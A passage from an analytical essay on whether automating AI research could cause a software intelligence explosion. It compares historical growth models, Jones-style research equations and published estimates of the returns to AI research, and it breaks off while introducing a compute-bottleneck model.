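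It is hard to tell whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps, and *A note on historical economic growth* treats both as possible. Hanson's curves, which have jumps, follow the data more closely than his best hyperbola, which had an average error of 10%. But each of his curves has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. On a smooth curve, growth would have to pass through 5%, 10% and 20% a year, which would give some warning. In Hanson's example of a jump, the economy takes about six years to go from ordinary growth to a doubling time of weeks.

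Roodman's tests of his model are evidence against a perfectly smooth growth curve. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, and every observation since 1990 was low relative to the forecasts. A correct model would have produced a more even scatter of high and low results. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower.

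The recent slowdown is a problem for both methods. World growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. In Hanson's three-curve version, the industrial era overtakes the older ones in 2020, when growth should be the average of the old and new growth rates, or about 5.5% a year. For a hyperbola, the time left until the singularity is 1 / (B × growth rate), so with B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%, ignoring random shocks. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. De Long's series adds about 0.7 percentage points a year for better goods, but this closes less than half of the gap between Hanson's predicted growth and actual growth.

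Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. Davidson adds that 120 years of steady growth is too short to rule out another increase in the growth rate. These are good reasons not to dismiss an acceleration, but they don't support expecting one by 2047 or at any particular speed.

### Whether a past tenfold rise is a precedent

Davidson estimates that annual growth in the world economy first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades.

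The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks this argument is weak because the ratio depends on the starting point. A rise to 3% is a tenfold increase from 0.3%, a hundredfold increase from 0.03%, and an infinite increase from zero. By the same logic, history would be a precedent for growth of 300% a year, or any other rate. The increase in percentage points hardly depends on the ancient growth rate. That increase has been about three points, and nobody has observed one of thirty.

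Jones also notes that if income per person grew by 30% a year, it would be about 700 times as high after 25 years, which he rounds to a thousandfold. By comparison, American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Growth that fast would require firms to replace their equipment repeatedly, and owners and workers with a stake in the old technology would try to stop them.

Davidson agreed that the exact ratio deserves little weight, but he defended the argument with an imagined debate between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other answers that growth has only ever risen by 0.3 points and that 3% would be absurd because it would squeeze centuries of progress into a decade. The first economist was right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates sustained for several doublings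 of output, which would exclude starting points close to zero.

The restriction is sensible, but hindsight makes the debate look more persuasive than it is. Growth was already about 3% in 1910, and an economist who predicted another tenfold rise then would have been wrong for more than a century. Davidson's reply shows only that an unprecedented growth rate is not impossible, which is all he claimed.

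He pointed out that most early progress supported larger populations instead of higher incomes, so a decade of 30% growth would be closer to a repeat of the last hundred years than of all history. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the point. He found a decade of such growth more plausible, but still considered sustained 30% growth very extreme, since a century of it would multiply income 250 billion times.

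The forecast depends heavily on whether accelerations are measured as ratios or in percentage points. If the next acceleration adds three points, as the last one did, growth will be about 6% a year and the economy will double every 12 years. If growth rises tenfold, the economy will double every 2.6 years, and if growth rises by as much as in Hanson's three-curve version, about every two weeks. All three forecasts extend a real acceleration in the past. Those accelerations show that growth can speed up greatly, but two or three are too few to show which rule the next one would follow, and none of the rules identifies a cause that would let us choose between them.

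## The software feedback loop as an equation

Growth rates from economic history do not apply to AI systems, so many modellers model the feedback loop directly, with an equation for how fast software improves when AI does the research.

### Solomonoff's series

The simplest version of the loop is the speed explosion, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. Chalmers credits the idea to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), an essay by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The doubling times form a series:

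2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

When every term is the same fraction q of the one before, the sum is the first term divided by 1 − q, which here is 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 years. If each doubling took 90% as long as the last, the total would be 20 years. The standard model of AI software leads to the same kind of series, with q calculated from assumptions about research.

Solomonoff himself used two equations, which include the cost of the machines. N is the size of the computer science community, including AI systems, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

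dN/dt = R × x

dx/dt = a × N × x

Each year the community grows by R times x, where R is the yearly spending on AI and x is computing power per dollar. The percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community, and Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, a, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

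In this model N goes to infinity after about four and a half years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1, and after just over 21 years if R is 0.01. Solomonoff's own scenario had R at 0.1, with spending of $10 million a year when machines equal to the human community cost $100 million. Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep lowering the price of computing.

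The equation's weak point is the constant a, which implies that a community of a given size always improves computing by the same percentage, however many of the easy discoveries have already been made. Hanson raised this objection on a mailing list in 1996, suggesting that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer to improve further. Yudkowsky replied that once designers ran on the computers they were designing, computers would improve faster than any task could get harder. But this assumes the disputed point, that a doubling always takes two years of the designers' own time.

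### Jones's research equation

Economists had made a similar assumption. In many growth models of the early 1990s, doubling the amount of research permanently raised the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, since the number of researchers had risen greatly without a matching rise in growth. He therefore modified the equation for the production of ideas. In the symbols used for AI software, it reads

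dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, and E is research effort, in units chosen so that the equation needs no further constant.

The duplication parameter λ determines how much the gain increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the gain. If λ is 0.5, doubling the gain takes four times the effort, because researchers repeat each other's work or have trouble coordinating.

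The depletion parameter β describes how past software progress affects further progress. If β is 0, a given effort always improves software by the same percentage, as in Solomonoff's equation for computing power. If β is 1, a given effort always adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is above 1, even the absolute gain shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

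g = E^λ / A^β

More effort raises the growth rate and past progress lowers it, so with constant effort, growth slows for any β above 0. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.2 and effort grows by 50% a year, growth in software quality settles at 60% a year. A laboratory that doubled its staff once and then stopped hiring would speed up its progress only temporarily. For a whole economy, Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, which determines how fast the number of researchers can rise.

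### Closing the loop

In Jones's model, the number of researchers depends on population. Full automation of AI research removes that dependence, because AI systems then supply the effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assume that with a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to software quality:

E = k × A

This is easiest to justify if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, and so how many can run on the same chips. If A measures the efficiency of training, doubling A produces a more capable system instead of more copies. The equation then also assumes that greater ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

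Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is the constant k^λ. This is the equation that Ord used to separate the shapes of growth, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. The growth rate is

g = c × A^(λ−β)

and it can behave in three ways:

- If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. Growth is hyperbolic.
- If λ equals β, so that r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. Growth is exponential.
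- If λ is less than β, so that r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Software quality keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

In Jones's steady state, effort that grows at a rate g can sustain growth in software quality of r × g. Under full automation, effort grows as fast as software quality. If r is above 1, this is faster than steady progress requires, so progress speeds up.

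The condition also matches Cunningham and colleagues' definition of the tipping point. A 1% improvement in software changes the yearly gain by (1 − β)% directly and by another λ% through the larger AI workforce. Progress accelerates if these effects total more than 1%. The direct effect is less than 1% whenever β is above 0, so any acceleration has to come from the larger AI workforce.

### From the growth rate to a date

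Because g is proportional to A^(λ−β), the growth rate itself grows λ − β times as fast as A does. Since A grows at the rate g,

dg/dt = (λ − β) × g²

If the growth rate starts at g₀, the solution is

g = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) × g₀ × t)

When λ is greater than β, the denominator reaches zero and the growth rate becomes infinite at

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) × g₀)

For example, if growth starts at 50% a year and λ − β is 0.4, t* is five years. The growth rate is twice its initial value after half of that time, ten times after 90%, and a hundred times after 99%.

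The equation also gives the fraction q in the series. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes q = 1/2^(λ−β) times as long as the one before. In the four-year series, λ − β is 1 and growth starts at 25% a year.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, put numbers into the model in September 2026. Their values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, are averages of uncertain estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so after each doubling, progress is about 31% faster and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

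For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency from software improvements alone. A tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings, because log₂(10) / 0.39 is about 8.5. They round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Software is then about 500 times as good as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the doublings continued forever, they would all fit within 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The formula for t* gives the same answer with g₀ at 13.5% a month. This is slightly below the 15.4% a month needed to double software in 4.5 months at a constant growth rate, because growth speeds up during the first doubling.

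The result is very sensitive to λ − β. The table repeats the sum with λ fixed at 1.40 and larger values of β. The 17-month total comes from Chan and colleagues, and the others are new calculations with their formula.

| | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.78 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
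| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 3.3 years |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Speed of progress afterwards | 11 times as fast | unchanged | one eleventh as fast |
| Infinitely many doublings | 19 months | no finite total | no finite total |

All three cases have full automation, the same first doubling time and the same 500-fold improvement. They differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find, but the slowest takes almost nine times as long as the fastest.

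The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprising, because Ord gives λ as at most 1 in Jones's model. At 1.40, twice the effort would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff suggested a possible reason for λ to exceed 1 with future machines, but his conjecture doesn't explain a value above 1 in data on human researchers. Human scientists can exchange ideas only slowly, through words, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything the others were doing. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive.

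### What the equation leaves out

Research effort is the only input in this model, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add compute by combining labour and experimental compute in a production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1. When compute is fixed, they replace λ with α × λ, where α is the weight of labour in research. If α were 0.5, a λ of 1.40 would become 0.70. This is less than the β of 1.01, so the loop in the example would slow down instead of speeding up.

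Training data can limit progress in a similar way, because the supply of new data does not double when software does. E is also not proportional to A if people still have to do some of the tasks, because total effort then rises more slowly than the AI part of it.

The equation also has no delays, so every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI system can take three months or more, which is longer than every doubling after the second in their example. Developers would have to find most later improvements without a full training run, or make the runs much shorter.

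Another problem is that the equation has to cover a very large increase in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI systems cost as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day. Their example avoids this result by starting from today's pace. They acknowledge that economists have tested such models only at growth rates of a few percent a year, and that the models may fail for very large amounts of research labour.

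The people who use these equations do not predict infinite software quality. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He expected large but finite growth, with the scientific community expanding at least a hundredfold over the 11 years of his scenario. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They expect r to eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

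Some economists have used the infinity as a reason to reject the equation. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a paper that rejects any model in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite future date or starts from zero at a definite past one. The first condition rules out hyperbolic growth and the second rules out slower-than-exponential growth, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg answers that a simplified model of a complex process need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which mark the limits of the theories without making them useless elsewhere. This is a good defence of hyperbolic models in general, but any particular one still has to fit the period before the singularity.

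### Why r does not determine the speed

If r is above 1 and the model's other assumptions hold, progress will accelerate at first. The speed of progress also depends on the difference λ − β, the initial growth rate and the distance to any ceiling. The calculations below are variations on an example from Chan and colleagues and do not appear in any of the papers.

Suppose both parameters were half as large, with λ at 0.70 and β at 0.505. Their ratio, r, would still be 1.39, but λ − β would fall to 0.195. A tenfold speed-up would take 32 months instead of 17 and require software to become about 130,000 times as good, instead of about 370. Davidson and Houlden's formula for the change in doubling time therefore uses both r and λ, with λ adjusted for compute.

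If r is just above 1, the acceleration may hardly matter. With λ − β at 0.01, progress would be only about 44% faster than at the start even after software had improved by a factor of 10¹⁶, the most that Davidson and Houlden consider possible after full automation.

Every duration is proportional to the initial doubling time. Software quality doubled about every nine months by Cunningham and colleagues' GPT-2 measure. If the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, the tenfold speed-up would take almost three years.

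Full automation could also cause a sudden jump in the initial rate of software progress. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. The range is partly based on judgement, because some of their evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers.

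A jump of that size could matter more than whether r is above 1. In the right-hand column of the table, where r is 0.78, nine doublings take 12.5 years. If that loop started eight times as fast, the same nine doublings would take 19 months, almost the same as in the accelerating example. Progress would start very fast and end up slower than it is today, but the total improvement after a year and a half would be hard to distinguish from that of the accelerating loop.

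How long the acceleration can last depends on how far software efficiency is from its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation, software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.39, it would drop below 1 after 28% of the doublings, and progress would then slow down.

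Under this rule, with a ceiling a million times above the starting point, progress would peak at two to three times its initial speed and never reach the tenfold speed-up. With a ceiling 10¹⁶ times above it, progress would peak at roughly nine times its initial speed. If r stayed at 1.39 until software hit the lower ceiling, progress would be about 220 times as fast just before it stopped. The same starting value of r and the same ceiling can give peak speeds that differ almost a hundredfold, depending on how r changes. Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule is very specific and could be wrong in either direction.

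## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether a fully automated software loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Researchers have estimated r from software progress made while people still did almost all the research.

### The ratio of two growth rates

When progress is steady in Jones's equation, software quality grows r times as fast as research effort. If g_A and g_E are the growth rates of software quality and research effort, then

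r = λ / β = g_A / g_E

Estimating r therefore requires only the growth rates of software quality and research effort, not separate values for λ and β. If software quality doubles twice each time research effort doubles, r is 2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill collected suitable figures for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published in the newsletter of Epoch AI. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI software roughly tripled in quality each year, a continuous rate of 1.1. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, a rate of 0.85. If staff were the only research input, r would be

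1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3

But OpenAI's spending on compute also grew, by about 3.7-fold a year, a rate of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two thirds of the research budget, and they weight each input by its share of spending:

g_E = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

For the same company and the same software progress, r is above 1 (1.3) if only labour counts as research effort, and below 1 (0.96) if compute counts too. The labour-only figure attributes to staff progress that extra compute helped to produce. The gap is even wider when compute stops growing, because AI can then expand only the labour part of research effort. If labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share of one third, which reduces 0.96 to 0.32.

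The forum comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* describes the same difficulty with different figures. Algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year, while effective labour grew 1.6-fold a year and hardware fourfold. If hardware caused nearly all of the improvement, the returns to labour must be weak.

### What the studies found

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues applied the ratio to several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research effort as research spending divided by researchers' wages. In computer chips, farming and drug development, a constant rate of progress required more and more research. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

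This result is compatible with a high r. A doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year, and an 18-fold rise over 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year, so r for chips, the ratio of the two, is about 5. Better chips did not replace the engineers who design chips, so progress did not explode. Chan and colleagues add that research spending also pays for equipment, so a ratio based on spending is higher than the return to labour alone.

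Bloom and his colleagues could study only fields where they could match progress to the research behind it. They gave up on studying the falling price of light because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had contributed to it.

Research effort is also hard to define for software. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) examined Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They measured its quality by how much less computing a new version needed to play as well as an old one. Research effort could mean the people working on the best chess programs or everyone working on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrower group usually grows much faster.

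Erdil and colleagues consider the ratio of growth rates a rough method. They developed statistical models that allow for random variation and for jumps, such as Stockfish's gain in 2020 from adopting neural networks. Research effort was still hard to measure, and they found that often no measure of it predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

Ho and Whitfill applied one of these models to three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and a single average growth rate for software quality in each field. The table compares their results with other estimates, most of them collected in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one of these estimates by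 comparing software progress with growth in the number of human researchers.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
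| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. If compute is fixed and the one-third adjustment applies, even the central estimate for language models falls to 0.63.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but some of them share data or methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Forethought's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Ho and Whitfill took their statistical method from Erdil and colleagues, and counted papers because earlier work had done so. An error in the shared data or method would affect several rows of the table.

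The separate estimates of λ and β are less reliable than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill's fits put λ above 1, which they call unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to estimate each parameter well, but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. Chan and colleagues' 17-month path to a tenfold speed-up depends on the difference λ − β, so it relies on the separate estimates and not just their ratio.

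### How much software improves each year

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1. They take software quality as tripling every year, and assume that research staff and the compute for experiments also triple. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They don't know how laboratories divide their research spending between staff and compute, but the weight given to each doesn't affect the result if both grow at the same rate.

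Their figure of 1 isn't directly comparable with the labour-only estimates, because Cunningham and colleagues count staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as parts of research effort. In a labour-only model, r alone determines whether progress accelerates after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the return by two other elasticities, which measure how much capability rises with better software and how much total research effort rises with capability. A return of 1 in their model therefore doesn't put AI research at the tipping point.

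The rate of software progress is also uncertain. The estimate that it triples each year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The study covers pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Estimates that include later stages are higher. For the whole development process, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

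The last column below is a new calculation that repeats their division for other estimates of software progress, assuming throughout that research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly improvement | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.08 |
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at the scale of leading systems | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
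| Pretraining, 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 0.90 |
| Compute needed to run a model with a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.06 |
| Whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Training efficiency, as used by Chan and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 1.7 |
| Whole development process, higher estimate | tenfold | 2.1 |

Estimates based on prices are even larger. The price of using a language model with a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware, business decisions and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run, so they don't directly measure software progress.

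Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If AI coding is now a large part of research effort, that effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. They keep the threefold rate because their estimate of software progress also predates this change.

### Gains that depend on growing compute

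Estimates of r based on historical data assume that software would have improved as much without the growth in compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the scale of leading systems. The innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700 to this gain, while changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, belongs to the first group because it saves a great deal of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

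Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations. The usual method assumes that capability is C = A × T, where T is training compute, and calculates software quality as C / T. Their extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it from 100 to a million has no effect, whereas in the usual model it would multiply capability by 10,000. As long as A and T grow together, someone who calculates C / T sees steady software progress and has no sign that it would stop if compute did.

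This bias makes r too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Its size is uncertain because developers choose which kinds of algorithms to look for. While compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to seek algorithms that work well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with fixed compute might instead find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The 2.6-fold figure is therefore not an upper limit on what such researchers could achieve.

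### Other errors and their direction

Counting too few of the people who contribute to progress tends to make r too low. For example, a count of language-model papers leaves out computer vision researchers, whose work largely produced the residual connections that language models use. OpenAI's researchers also learn from published academic work, which a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out. Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's proxy as a count of authors, which would have the same gaps. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading laboratories, so including it would lower g_E and raise r.

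The choice of which staff to count can matter as much as the treatment of compute. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff grow by about 23% a year across the AI sector, but by a factor of about 2.3 a year at the leading laboratories. Using the sector's growth would make labour-only estimates about four times as high. The sector would be too broad a measure if many of its staff contribute little to the best models, which is plausible because ideas from outside the leading laboratories may not work at the scale of the largest training runs.

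Leaving out post-training also makes r too low. After pretraining, developers improve a model with further training and with software that lets it use tools. If a laboratory's staff count includes the people who do this work but the measure of progress omits their results, the ratio's numerator is too small.

Assuming steady growth can cause errors in either direction. In Jones's equation, g_A / g_E is below r when software progress is speeding up and above r when it is slowing down. Ho and Whitfill think that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have sped up progress around 2024, but they could not check this because they had only average growth rates.

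The largest extrapolation is in research effort. The US research workforce took seven decades to grow 100-fold, but Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated workforce could grow as much in months or years. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may be limited by how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work, coordinate and combine their results. In his alternative to Jones's equation, the usefulness of extra effort depends on the software quality already reached, so a sudden increase in effort has a limited effect. If he is right, even an accurate estimate of past r would overstate the immediate speed-up.

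### More researchers or better ones

Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers or give them work that AI could not do before. Most estimates of r combine these two effects in one index. Tadepalli objects that this lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. In the usual equation, for example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

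He therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is AI systems' research output per unit of compute on tasks they can already do, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Unlike in ordinary usage, a system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

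For the efficiency return, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate based on the fall in compute needed to run models with a fixed science-test score. The other three estimates, which are based on the 231 language models, computer vision and Gundlach's scale-independent gains, share the rest equally.

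The capability return needs an estimate of how fast the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that remained, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in the formula:

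r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.61 is an assumed elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The paper's own figure for r_C, without the rounding, is 3.45.

Progress accelerates in this model only if both returns are above 1, and in the long run the lower return determines how strongly it accelerates. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI systems become very productive at some tasks, but the tasks people still do limit progress. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed amount of compute is spread over more tasks and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

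Efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their ranges of uncertainty, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the combinations. Only efficiency fell short of 1 in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in another 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

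The finding that efficiency is the limit is more robust than the estimate that its return is above 1. The figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 test tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli's fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, that figure falls to 0.52 and the capability return falls to about 1.4, still above 1.07. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time of the horizon at about three months, which would raise the capability return without changing the limit set by efficiency. By contrast, the efficiency return would rise to about 1.26 if Gundlach's estimate were removed from the average, and fall to about 0.1 if it were the only estimate used.

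A value of 1.07 would also produce very little acceleration. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, each 1% increase in cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, raises the growth rate of AI technology by r − 1 percent, where r is the lower return. Doubling that growth rate would require cumulative research to grow about 20,000-fold at r = 1.07, but only a little more than twofold at r = 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models.

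The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could limit progress even if both conditions hold. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

Better measurements of efficiency would help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Laboratories could supply much of the missing data by publishing how much compute they use to train each model and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers.

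The effects of labour and compute are hard to separate in public data because both grew at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If teams with little compute made nearly as much progress as teams with more, a high labour-only estimate of r would be easier to defend. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

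Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far researchers can progress without large experiments. Another proposal is to train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of the measured software progress came from better data. The most informative tests would use training runs as large as the leading systems' own, and few organisations can afford runs of that size.

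Cunningham and colleagues describe METR's attempt at a more direct measurement. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human work. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People continued to find improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run on one small model, so it gives no general value of r. The experiment does test an assumption behind all of the historical estimates, that AI research effort has the same returns as human research effort. In this case, the returns to AI effort fell much faster.

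## Limits set by compute and by tasks that are hard to automate

The historical estimates of r come from years in which research staff and compute grew together. Once AI does most of the research, AI labour could grow a thousandfold while a laboratory's chips and human staff stay the same. How much progress speeds up then depends on how well AI labour can substitute for chips and human staff.

### When one input grows a thousandfold

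Economists usually approach this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With L for research labour and K for the compute that researchers use in experiments, it is

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. The formula is undefined when σ equals 1, so economists use its limit there, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

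Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight. L then rises to 1,000, and later to a million, while K stays at 1.

| σ | F when L is 1,000 | Result | F when L is a million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^(−1/9))^(−9) | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1,000^0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^0.5)² | 266 | 250,500 | none |

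Whenever σ is below 1, the fixed input sets a ceiling on research effort, which in this example is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). But the ceiling may be too high to matter. At σ = 0.9, even a millionfold increase in labour leaves research effort at about a sixth of its maximum. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how far σ is below 1.

### Compute for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into Jones's research equation in place of research effort:

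dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

L = H + A × K_run / c

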